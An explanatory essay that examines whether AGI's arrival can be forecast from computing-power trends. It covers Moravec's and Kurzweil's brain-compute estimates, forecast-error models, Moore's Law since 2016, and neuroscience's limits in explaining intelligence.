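# Can AGI be forecast from computing trends without understanding how the brain produces intelligence?

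## The argument and the terms it uses

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work humans can. Many forecasts of when it will arrive are based on the growth of computing power. The reasoning is that computers get cheaper and faster at a fairly steady rate, so at some date they should have enough power to match a human mind. Critics reply that computing trends cannot show when machines will match the human mind, because nobody yet knows how the brain produces intelligence.

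John Markoff gave the popular form of this reply in *When Is the Singularity?*, published in the New York Times in April 2016. A month earlier AlphaGo, a program built by Google's DeepMind, had beaten the Go champion Lee Sedol, and some people in Silicon Valley took the win as a sign that thinking machines were close. Markoff criticized predictions of the "Singularity", the point at which machines overtake human intelligence, which the writer Vernor Vinge had placed between 2005 and 2030 and the inventor Ray Kurzweil in 2045. He wrote that biologists do not completely understand the basic mechanisms of biological intelligence, so computers have no good model of it to simulate. He also argued that the Singularity depends on Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, which seemed to him about to stall. He recalled that his own newspaper had reported in 1958 that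 the Navy would have a thinking machine in about a year for about $100,000, and that in the early 1960s the computer scientist John McCarthy had told his Pentagon funders that human-level machines would take a decade.

The complaint predates Markoff and is still made. In *Why we needn't fear the "singularity"*, Loeb (2015), a biomedical engineer, described the idea as a recipe that combines exponential growth in electronics with exponential growth in brain science and extrapolates. He added that the people who follow the recipe don't work in neuroscience. *Creating Intelligence* (2026), a proposal for AGI modelled on the brain, makes the related argument that scientists can describe a neurotransmitter in great detail but know very little about the brain at a computational level. It argues that the most realistic way forward is a theory that matches the brain's overall architecture.

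### From a trend to a date

Forecasters define AGI differently. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), defines it as a system at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the research organization RAND by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), defines it as a system that performs most economically valuable work at or above human level. The review also lists stricter definitions, including one that requires matching the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks. The choice of definition can move a forecast by decades. In a 2023 survey cited in the review, AI researchers gave a median of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labor, which also requires businesses to put the machines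 to work. All these definitions concern what a system can do, not whether it is conscious. Olkowski's *The brain is not a computer* conflates the two when it argues from the bodily origins of consciousness against replicating the mind in silicon.

A FLOP (floating-point operation) is one arithmetic operation, such as adding two numbers. The number of FLOP measures an amount of work, and FLOP/s, the number of operations per second, measures speed. A machine that runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, does 10²¹ FLOP of work. Forecasters usually compare a brain with a computer in FLOP/s, and they measure the computing used to train an AI model in total FLOP. The two units are easy to confuse. Sarma and colleagues, for example, describe training compute in a footnote as operations per second, although it is a total. Because the numbers are so large and uncertain,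 forecasters mostly talk in orders of magnitude, each of which is a factor of ten.

Moore's Law was originally a claim about the number of components on a chip. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) found that the number of components per chip at which each component was cheapest had grown by roughly "a factor of two per year". From five data points between 1959 and 1964, he projected that it would reach 65,000 in 1975. In 1975 he slowed the expected rate to a doubling every two years, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, a short history of the law. (Markoff attributes the two-year rate to the original 1965 observation.) Today people often use the name loosely for the falling price of computing. Genewein and colleagues put that trend at about 1.5 times as much computing per dollar each year, sustained over six decades.

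A threshold forecast turns such a trend into a date. The forecaster fixes how much computing AGI needs, typically from an estimate of the brain's own capacity, and dates AGI to the year when the trend reaches that amount. If computing grows by the same factor every year, then after some number of years the computing available today, multiplied by the growth factor once for each year, will equal the computing needed. Solving for the number of years gives:

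years to wait = log(computing needed / computing available) / log(yearly growth factor)

Suppose, for illustration, that AGI needs 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, the fastest affordable machine runs at 10¹⁵, and affordable speed doubles every year. Speed must then grow by a factor of 1,000, which takes about ten doublings, or ten years. If AGI actually needs a thousand times more, 10²¹ FLOP/s, the wait is about twenty years. An error of a factor of 1,000 in the requirement therefore shifts the forecast by only about ten years.

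The effect of an error depends on the growth rate, and the rates in current use vary widely. The table applies the formula to the growth factors that Genewein and colleagues give. The largest is for effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms.

| What grows | Yearly growth factor | Years per order of magnitude | Years to close a gap of 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
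| Computing per dollar | 1.5 | 5.7 | 17 |
| Training compute of the largest AI models | 4 | 1.7 | 5 |
| Effective compute | 10 | 1 | 3 |

A forecaster who picks a row must also put the threshold and the trend in the same unit, and must count better algorithms only once, either as growth in effective compute or as a fall in the computing needed.

### Two premises in one argument

Markoff's objection compresses several claims. Written out, it goes like this:

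(1) Neuroscience has little account of how the brain produces intelligence.

(2a) Engineers can build AGI only from such an account. Call this the design premise.

(2b) Only such an account can tell us how much computing AGI needs. Call this the measurement premise.

(3) So forecasts from computing trends cannot tell us when AGI will arrive.

Markoff states the design premise when he remarks that there is no good model to simulate. He does not state the measurement premise, but a reader could easily think he does, because both premises start from the fact that we don't know how the brain produces intelligence.

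Knowing how much computing AGI would take is independent of knowing how to build it. Someone could know how much computing a mind takes and have no design for one. Someone else could reach AGI by trial and error with no theory of the brain, yet have been unable to predict how much computing the search would take.

Either premise, together with (1), is enough to reach (3). If the design premise is true, the formula may give the right date for the hardware, but there will be nothing to run on it then. If the measurement premise is true, nobody can fill in the numerator. A defender of threshold forecasts therefore has to defeat both premises or deny (1).

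The argument from the design premise is incomplete, though. If brain science advanced at a predictable rate, a forecaster could also estimate when the missing account of the brain would arrive, then take the later of that date and the one from computing trends. Loeb mocked roughly this method. A critic therefore has to add that progress in understanding the brain does not follow a trend anyone can extrapolate.

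The word "only" is the weakest part of the measurement premise. An inspector can use a meter to measure how much power a factory draws without knowing what the factory makes. Similarly, a neuroscientist might set an upper limit on the brain's computing from the number of its cells and how often they signal, without a theory of what the signals achieve. Such a limit may or may not be useful, but setting it would not require a full account of intelligence.

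The sharpest criticism of threshold forecasts comes from *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, and does not rest on neuroscience in particular. He presents it in an invented dialogue with the roboticist Hans Moravec, who had forecast human-level machines for about 2010. Yudkowsky treats the timing of AGI as the result of three factors: the computing available over time, which people can graph; the rate of progress in knowledge of cognition and algorithms, which is much harder to quantify; and the amount of computing AGI requires at each level of that knowledge, about which "we know almost nothing". The computing requirement in the formula therefore falls as people learn more about how to build minds, but nobody knows how quickly.

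This goes further than (2b). Yudkowsky is confident that a builder who knew enough could make a mind as powerful as a human one with fewer operations per second than the brain uses, partly because chips can run long chains of steps far faster than neurons can. If he is right, even a perfect measurement of the brain would show only how much computation evolution's design needs, and the first AGI might need much less. It might also need more, if its builders understand too little. So a critic can accept that neuroscientists will someday measure the brain exactly and still reject the threshold.

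He illustrates the problem with a joke he calls Moore's Law of Mad Science, in which the minimum IQ needed to destroy the Earth falls by one point every year and a half. Even if the law were exactly true, people would know only that the danger was growing. They couldn't predict when the world would end, because nobody knows what the minimum IQ is now.

The joke is fair if the threshold is wholly unknown, but less fair if it is known roughly. In the dialogue, Moravec (whose lines Yudkowsky invented) replies that two order-of-magnitude errors in the same direction would shift his date by only about seven years. The formula gives this result when computing grows a little under twofold a year, because the date depends on the logarithm of the threshold. A forecaster still needs a rough estimate of the threshold to use the formula. The dispute over the measurement premise is thus largely about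 how far off that estimate could be, which "we do not understand the brain" leaves open. Sarma and colleagues say that estimates of the brain's computing differ by orders of magnitude depending on what people measure and how, and that forecasters assume the step from brain-equivalent computing to AGI without having demonstrated it. The disagreement among estimates widens a forecast by an amount one can calculate. The undemonstrated step is the more serious problem, since no rate of growth in computing makes it smaller.

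### Impossible, far off, or undated

People who accept the argument often draw a stronger conclusion than (3), which is only that computing trends do not reveal when AGI will arrive. Some conclude that AGI is impossible, and others that it is far off. In his summary, Markoff suggested both by telling his readers that they won't be obsolete "for a long time, if ever".

Present ignorance cannot show that AGI is impossible, because people may later learn what they do not yet know. Philosophers who defend impossibility recognize this and make a different argument. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, hold that AGI is "not merely distant or difficult" but impossible. They reason that computers can only run algorithms, that algorithms implement mathematical models, and that human intelligence comes from an organism in its natural and social surroundings,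 a complex system that no one will ever be able to model adequately. They argue this because such a system keeps changing in ways its past does not determine, so past data are never a representative sample of what comes next. They accept that the brain is physical, and they state explicitly that their case does not depend on hardware speed.

The argument therefore depends on the word "ever" and on a strong form of the design premise, that building general intelligence requires modeling the whole system that produces it in humans. Landgrebe and Smith grant that computers can run partial models of complex systems, and they count large language models among these. But AGI is usually defined by performance on tasks. A partial model that performed most cognitive tasks at the level of the median person would be AGI in the sense Genewein and colleagues use, even if it captured little of the human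 organism. Landgrebe and Smith need to show that no partial model can reach that level, which does not follow from the claim that no one can model the total behavior of a brain.

The claim that AGI is far off also needs extra evidence, because the threshold is unknown and may be far more computing than anyone supposes, or far less. Yudkowsky makes a parallel point about dates. Two years before nuclear weapons and powered flight were achieved, some people were saying that each was fifty years away, while others had announced success decades too early. The failed promises from 1958 and the 1960s that Markoff cites are a reason to distrust confident early dates, but they do little to support confident late ones.

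Markoff's better evidence for a long wait is the slowdown in chips. In the formula, slower growth lengthens the wait when computers still fall short of what AGI needs. If computing grew by only 10 percent a year, closing a gap of a factor of 1,000 would take 72 years. But if today's computers already meet or exceed what AGI needs, the logarithm in the numerator is zero or negative, the hardware is ready, and it makes no difference whether chips improve again. A critic who says that a stall puts AGI far away therefore has to claim at least that the threshold lies well above the computing now available. That claim is hard to defend for someone who has just argued that nobody can know the threshold. Markoff could avoid this problem by relying on the design premise alone and saying that the missing theory will take a very long time, but he would then need a forecast for neuroscience, and Moore's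 Law would no longer be part of his argument.

That leaves the modest conclusion, which ignorance does support. Yudkowsky accepts it. He thinks "AGI eventually" is a reasonable prediction, because human brains show that the problem can be solved and people keep making slow progress on it, but he doesn't think it is reasonable to predict a particular year.

A forecaster can narrow down the hardware date without knowing the exact threshold. If the threshold is known only to within a range of six orders of magnitude, the possible dates span six years if the relevant computing grows tenfold a year, and 34 years if it grows by 50% a year.

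## Forecasts from the growth of computing power: Moravec and Kurzweil

The best-known threshold forecasts came from Hans Moravec, of Carnegie Mellon University, and Ray Kurzweil. Moravec started in the early 1970s, when he found that his laboratory's mainframe was much too slow to process stereo images as they arrived. He reasoned that if computers were too slow for one small visual task, they were much further from doing the work of a whole nervous system. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls that his adviser, John McCarthy, disagreed and thought existing computers were already fast enough for human-level AI. McCarthy believed the field needed theoretical breakthroughs instead, which he jokingly put at two Newtons and three Einsteins.

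In 1974 Moravec wrote up a first estimate of the brain's computing power. He compared switching operations in the brain with those in circuits and got about 10¹² operations per second, at a time when AI researchers' computers performed about a million. He thought an effort on the scale of the Apollo program could wire together a million microprocessors in about ten years.

### From the retina to the brain

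For his book *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec wanted a piece of the nervous system that people understood well enough to copy. He chose the retina. Its cells pick out edges and movement as well as sensing light, and programs for robot vision do similar work, so he could count how many instructions a computer needs for the same job. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, gives the steps:

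- The optic nerve has about a million fibers, each of which reports edges or movement in one patch of the image.
- The retina processes about ten images a second, which makes 10 million detections a second.
- A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions per detection.

Multiplying these gives 10⁹ instructions per second for the retina. In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec noted that a Cray 2, one of the leading supercomputers of the time, had this much power, and that matching a whole brain would take ten thousand of them.

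The factor of ten thousand is the weak step. In 1988 Moravec scaled up from the retina by the number of neurons and got 10¹³ operations per second for the brain. In 1998 he scaled by volume, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. A brain of 1,500 cubic centimeters is about 100,000 times as large as a retina, so his estimate rose to 10¹⁴. But the 1998 paper also puts the retina at 100 million neurons and the brain at 100 billion, a ratio of only 1,000, and scaling by those counts would give 10¹². Estimates based on the same retina can therefore differ by a factor of 100, depending on what one assumes a larger neuron does.

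| Estimate | How Moravec got it | Operations per second | When he expected the hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | Switching operations in the brain | 10¹² | In about ten years, with an Apollo-scale effort |
| 1988 | Retina, scaled by neurons | 10¹³ | In a $10 million supercomputer before 2010, in a $1,000 computer by 2030 |
| 1998 | Retina, scaled by volume | 10¹⁴ | In supercomputers by about 2008, in $1,000 computers in the 2020s |

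These dates are for hardware. In Yudkowsky's dialogue, Moravec promises strong AI in about 2010, but the real Moravec gave that date for a supercomputer and doubted that anyone would use one to create a humanlike mind. In 1998 he asked why anybody would tie up a $20 million machine to make one artificial human when millions of real ones were available. He expected humanlike machines to make economic sense once their "brains" cost about $1,000. In *Rise of the Robots*, he gave a later date still, predicting that computers running 100 trillion instructions per second would start to rival human intelligence by 2050. That is roughly two decades after the cheap hardware, and the retina calculation does not show how long that interval should be.

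Moravec offered two checks on his figure of 10¹⁴ instructions per second. The first used Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, and an ordinary chess program needs about 16,000 instructions for each, so it was equivalent at chess to about 3 × 10¹² instructions per second, a thirtieth of Moravec's figure. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth, and concluded that the match supported his estimate. But nobody had measured Kasparov's efficiency, and a different guess would have supported a different estimate. The second check used memory. At one byte per synapse (a connection between neurons), the brain's 100 trillion synapses hold 10¹⁴ bytes, and computers have usually had about one byte of memory for each instruction per second.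 This agrees with 10¹⁴, but it assumes that the brain has the same ratio of memory to speed as computers, a ratio that computer buyers settled on for convenience.

The calculation still partly answers the measurement premise. Moravec had no theory of intelligence and needed only an account of the retina and the assumption that the rest of the brain does about as much useful computing per cubic centimeter. That assumption could be badly wrong, since the retina does a fixed and fairly simple job.

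He also recognized that the computing power needed depends on what programmers know. His figure of 10¹⁴ is for efficient programs that reproduce the combined work of about a thousand neurons at a time. In his essay *ripples and puddles*, he granted that representing every neuron would take more computing, "maybe a lot", but said programmers would not have to find efficient algorithms if they had good models of neurons and a wiring diagram.

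### Kurzweil's 2029 and 2045

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil used a higher figure, 10¹⁶ calculations per second. He started from Moravec's retina-based estimate and added two similar calculations. A program that locates sounds as well as people do needed about 10¹¹ calculations per second, and the brain regions that locate sounds hold at least 0.1 percent of the brain's neurons, which suggests about 10¹⁴ for the whole brain. A simulation of 10,000 neurons in the cerebellum, a region that helps control movement, needed 10⁸, which scales to 10¹⁵. He chose 10¹⁶ to be conservative. In the book's appendix, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), he also estimated the computation needed to simulate the important details of every neuron and connection. He multiplied 10¹¹ neurons by 1,000 connections each, 100 signals per second and 1,000 calculations per signal to get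 10¹⁹.

The appendix also contains a theory of why computing grows. Kurzweil assumed that the power of computers is proportional to knowledge of how to build them, and that this knowledge grows in proportion to computing power. Those two assumptions give exponential growth. He then added that spending on computing grows exponentially too, and the result is "double exponential" growth, in which the growth rate itself keeps rising. The curve he fitted to twentieth-century machines was:

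calculations per second for $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

Kurzweil projected that $1,000 would buy 10¹⁶ calculations per second, his estimate for one human brain, in about 2023, and 10²⁶, the equivalent of ten billion brains, in about 2049.

Kurzweil's date of 2029 is for a computer that passes the Turing test, meaning that judges conversing with it by text cannot tell it from a person. He reached the date by adding time for software to a hardware date. In the main text of the book, he expected the hardware to be available for $1,000 by around 2020 and the software about a decade later. In a 2024 interview with Science Friday, he described the prediction, first made in 1999, as covering AGI as well.

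Kurzweil's date of 2045 marks the Singularity, not the crossing of any threshold for AGI. AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, reconstructed his reasoning in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015). He expected $1,000 to buy 10¹⁷ calculations per second in the early 2030s. The world would be spending about a trillion dollars a year on computing, so each year's new machines would add 10²⁶ calculations per second, equal to all living human brains. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 would buy 10²⁶, and each year's new machines would equal a billion times all human brains. Kurzweil considered only the second change profound enough to call the Singularity. AI Impacts objected that he didn't explain why a billion was the right multiple, or why the events of the early 2030s would not already be disruptive.

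Kurzweil repeated both dates in *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), where he reported that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing, after inflation, as it had when his 2005 book came out. "So we have kept on schedule for the Singularity", he wrote. MIT News' *Ray Kurzweil ’70 reinforces his optimism in tech progress* (2025) quotes him repeating 2045 in a talk that October. In September 2026, a Hungarian news story, itmania.hu's *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint*, reported that he stood by his old forecast of about 2029.

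The 11,200-fold growth that Kurzweil reports over 18 years is fast, but the curve fitted in his own appendix rises about 220,000-fold between 2005 and 2023, roughly twenty times more. He now puts the doubling time at about sixteen months, and at that rate a twentyfold shortfall takes about six years to make up. The delay is greater for his longer forecast. Getting from one brain for $1,000 to ten billion brains for $1,000 takes 26 years on the 2005 curve, which keeps steepening, but 44 years at a steady sixteen-month doubling. If AI reaches human level by 2029, Kurzweil will have been right about that date, but the price of computing will not have followed the curve he used to support the later one.

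### What happened when the hardware arrived

The TOP500 list, published twice a year, ranks supercomputers by the floating-point operations per second they sustain when solving a large system of linear equations. Moravec and Kurzweil counted instructions or "calculations" instead, so their figures are only roughly comparable with the list's, but the differences are small compared with the orders of magnitude in their forecasts.

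| Operations per second | Whose brain estimate | First machine past it on the TOP500 | List |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | Moravec, 1988 | Earth Simulator, Japan (3.6 × 10¹³) | June 2002 |
| 10¹⁴ | Moravec, 1998 | BlueGene/L, United States (1.4 × 10¹⁴) | June 2005 |
| 10¹⁵ | Neither | Roadrunner, United States (1.03 × 10¹⁵) | June 2008 |
| 10¹⁶ | Kurzweil, 2005 | K computer, Japan (1.05 × 10¹⁶) | November 2011 |

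Supercomputers passed 10¹³ operations per second in 2002, earlier than Moravec predicted. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* credits him in a footnote with predicting the date almost exactly, but it gives the date as 2008, when supercomputers reached 10¹⁵. The price also fell sooner than he predicted. In 2004 he noted that Virginia Tech had linked 1,100 Macintosh computers into a machine that exceeded 10¹³ for about $6 million. So he was too cautious about computing power and its price, the part of his forecast that he could graph.

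No AGI followed any of these crossings, but hardly anyone used these machines to try to build it. They mostly ran physical simulations, as Moravec had predicted. The absence of AGI is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that the brain estimates were too low, or that McCarthy was right and the theory was missing.

In 1998 Moravec argued that the computers available to individual AI projects had stayed at about 1 MIPS (a million instructions per second) from 1960 to 1990, because falling prices led laboratories to buy cheaper machines rather than faster ones. The power available to each project began to double yearly only after 1990, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998. He thought this explained why programs had begun to read print, recognize speech and steer cars across the country. On his account, the people whose failed promises Markoff cited against AGI forecasts had only as much computing power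 as an insect.

If the computing has to be cheap, the crossing is much more recent. Nvidia's GeForce RTX 5090, a graphics card for home computers, went on sale in January 2025 at a list price of $1,999 and can perform about 10¹⁴ operations per second. Moravec's 1998 forecast that home computers would have that much power before 2030 was therefore about right. But adding one of these cards doesn't turn a home computer into an AGI, even though AI programs are far better now than in 1998. Moravec had partly allowed for this. He expected factories to train robot programs on supercomputers perhaps a thousand times more powerful than the robots' own computers, and then to copy the results. Such a supercomputer would perform about 10¹⁷ operations per second, a level that the Summit supercomputer in the United States passed in June 2018.

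Yudkowsky identifies three factors and argues that Moravec's forecast failed because he graphed only one, the available computing. Moravec left out knowledge of algorithms and how much computing AGI needs at each level of that knowledge, and ignorance of either is enough to ruin the forecast. This explanation fits the record well, since the computing came early but programmers in 2005 had no method for turning 10¹⁴ operations per second into a general intelligence.

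Yudkowsky also supports his view that AGI could need less computing than a brain by noting that the brain's computation is about half a million times less energy-efficient than the thermodynamic limit for its temperature. This shows that the brain wastes energy on each operation, but not that it performs more operations than it needs. His comparison of serial and parallel computing better supports that conclusion.

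Kurzweil did try to chart the growth of knowledge about the brain. In an earlier interview, Edge's *The Singularity*, he had acknowledged that people disputed the software more than the hardware. By 2005 he argued that the resolution of brain scanners was doubling every year, that databases of brain scans and models were doubling about as fast, and that working models followed closely behind the data. AI Impacts pointed out that this shows at most that understanding grows quickly in some sense. Kurzweil never measured in years how far the understanding had to go, so he could not show that it would arrive with the hardware. Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, disputed that understanding was growing exponentially at all. Scanner resolution, like chip speed, measures researchers' tools rather than how much they have worked out about the brain.

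### Extending a trend without knowing its cause

Yudkowsky's criticism does not apply to the computing curve itself. Critics sometimes also object that Moravec and Kurzweil extended that curve decades into the future without knowing which inventions would keep it going. In 1998 Moravec expected quantum interference devices to replace ordinary transistors as chips shrank. They did not, but computing kept getting cheaper.

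J. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond tested this kind of forecast in *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?* (2016). They collected cost histories for 53 technologies, including chemicals, solar panels and computer memory, and used no theory of why any of them got cheaper. Their model treats the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift: each year it changes by an average amount plus a random shock. They then went back through the records, pretended at each date to know only the preceding few years, forecast the years after that, and compared the forecasts with what had happened. In the simplest version of the model, the typical error grows as

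√(τ + τ²/m)

where τ is the number of years ahead and m is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the average. The first term comes from shocks that have not happened yet. The second comes from having estimated the rate of progress wrongly, and over long periods it dominates. Farmer and Lafond set m to 5 in their tests. At that setting the formula makes the typical error about three times as large at five years as at one year, and about nine times as large at twenty. Shocks also tended to persist from one year to the next, which widened the errors further. With that correction, the errors for very different technologies followed roughly the same distribution.

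As a rough example, if yearly shocks are about 20 percent, a twenty-year forecast made from five years of data will typically be wrong by a factor of about seven. If computing per dollar grows by a factor of 1.5 each year, that error shifts the predicted date for reaching a given level by about five years. With forty years of data, the error is typically a factor of about three, which shifts the date by less than three years.

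The second term also suggests where Kurzweil went wrong. Computing per dollar grew unusually fast in the 1990s. Moravec reported in 1998 that performance seemed to be doubling every twelve months, after decades of doubling every two years. Kurzweil treated the speedup as part of a law and projected further acceleration. A forecaster who allowed that the speedup might not last would have come closer. Kurzweil had a theory of the cause, which Farmer and Lafond did without, and it made his forecast worse.

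Their sample may favor technologies that improved, because they kept only those with a clear trend of improvement, and people tend to compile long cost records for products that are succeeding. *Review of Kurzweil, 'The Singularity is Near'* accuses Kurzweil of choosing his examples in a similar way. One commenter there cited aircraft, noting that the speed record for a crewed plane dated from 1976. Another cited computer clock speeds, which had stopped rising even as other measures of chip performance improved. A forecaster in 1970 could not have known from the curve alone that aircraft speeds were about to level off.

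There is a fair case for extending a trend without knowing its cause when the trend measures the quantity being forecast, the record is long, and past errors show how wide to make the range. The price of computing meets these conditions, but the arrival of AGI does not, because no one has a record of earlier cases in which hardware reached some level and a general intelligence followed.

Moravec tried to supply part of that record. He observed that 1 MIPS was enough for a program to track a white line, 10 MIPS for complex gray patches and 100 MIPS for moderately unpredictable features such as roads. He compared a 100-MIPS robot to a housefly. This is a sensible way to connect computing with ability, and better evidence than the speed of a supercomputer. But his data stopped at about 10,000 MIPS, where programs could pick objects out of clutter, and his estimate for a human was ten thousand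 times higher.

### Moore's Law since 2016

Markoff thought in 2016 that Moore's Law was about to stall, and the chip industry partly agreed. That year it published the last edition of its joint technology roadmap, which projected that transistors would stop shrinking in the early 2020s. Transistors did become harder to shrink, and each new generation of chips now brings a smaller gain in density than earlier generations did. But manufacturers kept raising the number of transistors per chip by using more silicon. Nvidia's main data-center chip of 2016, the P100, had 15.3 billion transistors. The B200, announced in 2024, has 208 billion on two joined pieces of silicon, and Rubin, presented in January 2026, has 336 billion. If joined pieces count as one chip, the number of transistors per chip has still doubled about every two years.

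AI chips' speed at AI work grew faster than their transistor counts. The P100 could perform about 21 trillion 16-bit operations per second. The B200 can perform about 2,250 trillion, more than 100 times as many, with only 14 times the transistors. Much of the difference came from circuits that Nvidia added for multiplying matrices, the main operation in AI models. These circuits help little with other kinds of programs, so the hundredfold increase overstates how much computing in general has improved. A B200 also costs several times as much as a P100 did.

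Computing power per dollar has grown more slowly than in the 1990s, but it is still growing. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* put the yearly fall in AI hardware costs at about 30 percent, so the same money buys roughly 1.4 times as much computing as the year before. Genewein and colleagues use a similar factor, 1.5, while Kurzweil's sixteen-month doubling works out to nearly 1.7 a year. Markoff has so far been wrong about a stall, but the long acceleration that Kurzweil expected has not happened either.

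The computing used to train the largest AI models has grown much faster, about fourfold a year, mostly because companies have bought more chips. Moravec and Kurzweil had little reason to track this growth, since they were forecasting when computing power equal to the brain's would become cheap. It is also harder to extrapolate than the price of computing, because it depends on how much investors are willing to spend.

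Kurzweil calculated in 2005 that if his estimate of the brain's computing power were a thousand times too low, the Singularity would come only about eight years later. At today's slower growth rates, the same error would delay it by 17 to 20 years.

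## What it means to understand how the brain produces intelligence

Kurzweil thought that understanding of the brain was growing exponentially, and Paul Allen thought it was not. Neither view is easy to check, because scientists use "understanding" to mean at least four things: predicting what a brain will do, controlling what it does, explaining what it computes and how, and building something that does the same job. Since scientists can do some of these without the others, the premise that neuroscientists understand little about how the brain produces intelligence may be true in one sense and false in another.

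Prediction is the easiest to test. Researchers show an animal a new picture and check how well a model predicted the strength of a given neuron's response. But a model can predict well for the wrong reasons. Serre and Pavlick (2025), in *From Prediction to Understanding*, give the example of Ptolemy, who accurately predicted the positions of the planets from a false theory in which they moved on circles upon circles. They also describe AI models trained on orbits generated with Newton's laws. These models predicted orbits accurately but failed at related physics tasks, which suggests that they had not learned the laws. Prediction still helps with explanation, since a correct explanation should yield correct predictions. *The Algonauts Project 2025 Challenge* (2025), which describes a contest to predict brain responses to films, points out that researchers can use predictions to choose between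 rival theories.

Researchers have gone a step further and used models to control neural activity. In *Neural population control via deep image synthesis*, Bashivan et al. (2019) used an artificial neural network to design pictures that would strongly activate chosen neurons in V4, a middle stage of the monkey visual system. The network had learned to recognize objects from more than a million labeled images, and the researchers had matched some of its units to real neurons. On average, the chosen neurons were about 40 percent more active than when the monkeys saw natural pictures. MIT News' *Putting vision models to the test* quotes the senior researcher, James DiCarlo: "Whether you understand how the model works or not, it's already useful". DiCarlo's laboratory later extended the method to a higher visual area. In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity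 via natural vision perturbations*, Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) changed ordinary photographs so slightly that a person would hardly notice. The intended change in neural activity was about two and a half times as large as the unintended change, though smaller than their model had predicted.

A model that reliably predicts a system can be used to control it only if there is also some way to act on the system. Vision researchers have one because they choose what the animal sees, whereas astronomers can predict eclipses but cannot move the moon. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (2025) therefore goes too far in concluding that, in general, a model that reliably predicts a system can also control it.

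### Marr's three levels

Explanation is harder to define. The usual scheme comes from the British neuroscientist David Marr, whose book on vision came out in 1982. He separated three questions about any system that processes information: what it computes and why, what procedure it follows, and what physical parts carry out the procedure.

Marr's own example was a cash register. Suppose a customer buys one item for $18 and another for $27, and the register shows $45.

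- **What it computes.** The register adds. Marr also explained why addition is the right operation: buying nothing should cost nothing, the order of the items should not matter, splitting them into two piles should not change the total, and returning an item should cancel its price.
- **By what procedure.** A register that works in decimal adds 8 and 7, writes 5, carries 1, and then adds 1, 2 and 1 to get 4. A register that works in binary adds 10010 and 11011 to get 101101, which is also 45.
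- **In what hardware.** Gears can do this, and so can transistors or a child with a pencil.

A customer can tell that a cash register adds by checking the total, without knowing anything about its gears, while a mechanic could know every gear and still not realize that the machine adds. Marr thought brain scientists were often like the mechanic. He compared trying to understand perception by studying only neurons to trying to understand bird flight by studying only feathers.

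The levels clarify some versions of the objection. *Creating Intelligence*, for example, says that scientists know a good deal about the brain's hardware but little about the other levels.

### Neuroscience methods on a known chip

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested whether the standard methods of neuroscience lead to an explanation of this kind. They applied these methods to the MOS 6502, a processor that engineers already understood at every level. It was used in the Apple I, and a nearly identical version ran Atari's game console. A group called Visual6502 had earlier photographed the chip's silicon and worked out how its 3,510 switching transistors were connected. The simulation based on this wiring diagram tracked every transistor and wire accurately enough to run old games.

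Jonas and Kording treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as three behaviors of an animal. The simulator was too slow for anyone to play the games, so they studied the chip as each game started up.

They knew what a good answer would look like, because engineering students learn it. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, and a circuit called the decoder turns it into signals that switch on other parts. One instruction might make the arithmetic unit add the contents of two registers, which hold small amounts of data inside the chip. The result goes into a register or back to memory, and the chip fetches the next instruction. The arithmetic unit is made of adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors.

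In one test, Jonas and Kording copied lesion studies, in which researchers infer what a part of the brain does from what an animal can't do without it. They disabled one transistor at a time by fixing it in the "on" position, then checked whether each of three games still drew its first frame. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, while disabling any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Another 200 each stopped two games when disabled, and 186 each stopped only one. (The published counts add up to one more than the chip's total.) The transistors perform small operations, such as adding two bits, that have nothing to do with any particular game, but someone who did not know the chip might conclude from these results that some of them were specific to Donkey Kong.

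The other methods did little better:

| Method | Result | Comparison with the known design |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting transistors by their wiring | Several "types", such as those that hold data between clock ticks | The chip has only one physical type of transistor |
| Tuning curves, which relate a part's activity to the brightness of the latest pixel | A few transistors seemed strongly tuned to brightness | None of the five examples shown had a direct role in setting brightness |
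| Correlations among 64 transistors | Pairs looked almost independent, but the group was strongly coordinated, as in brains | Very simple interactions produced this pattern, so it reveals little about the design |
| Average activity of each region | Rhythms much like those in brain recordings | The rhythms were byproducts of the computation |
| Granger causality, which asks whether one region's past activity helps predict another's | Some correct links, such as from the registers to the accumulator, where results collect | It also linked two independent parts of the decoder, and in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers |
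| Reducing the activity of all 3,510 transistors to six patterns | Some patterns matched the clock and the signal for reading or writing memory | Both signals are real, but they explain little about how the chip processes information |

Jonas and Kording concluded that the methods found real structure but fell well short of the student's explanation, even though the researchers had complete data and could do any experiment. This was largely because the methods show which parts are active, or necessary, while a particular game starts, whereas the student's explanation describes operations that the chip combines differently for every program. They thought they would have learned more if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation, or if they had known that it contained adders and looked for them. The second approach requires some theory of what the chip computes before the recording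 begins.

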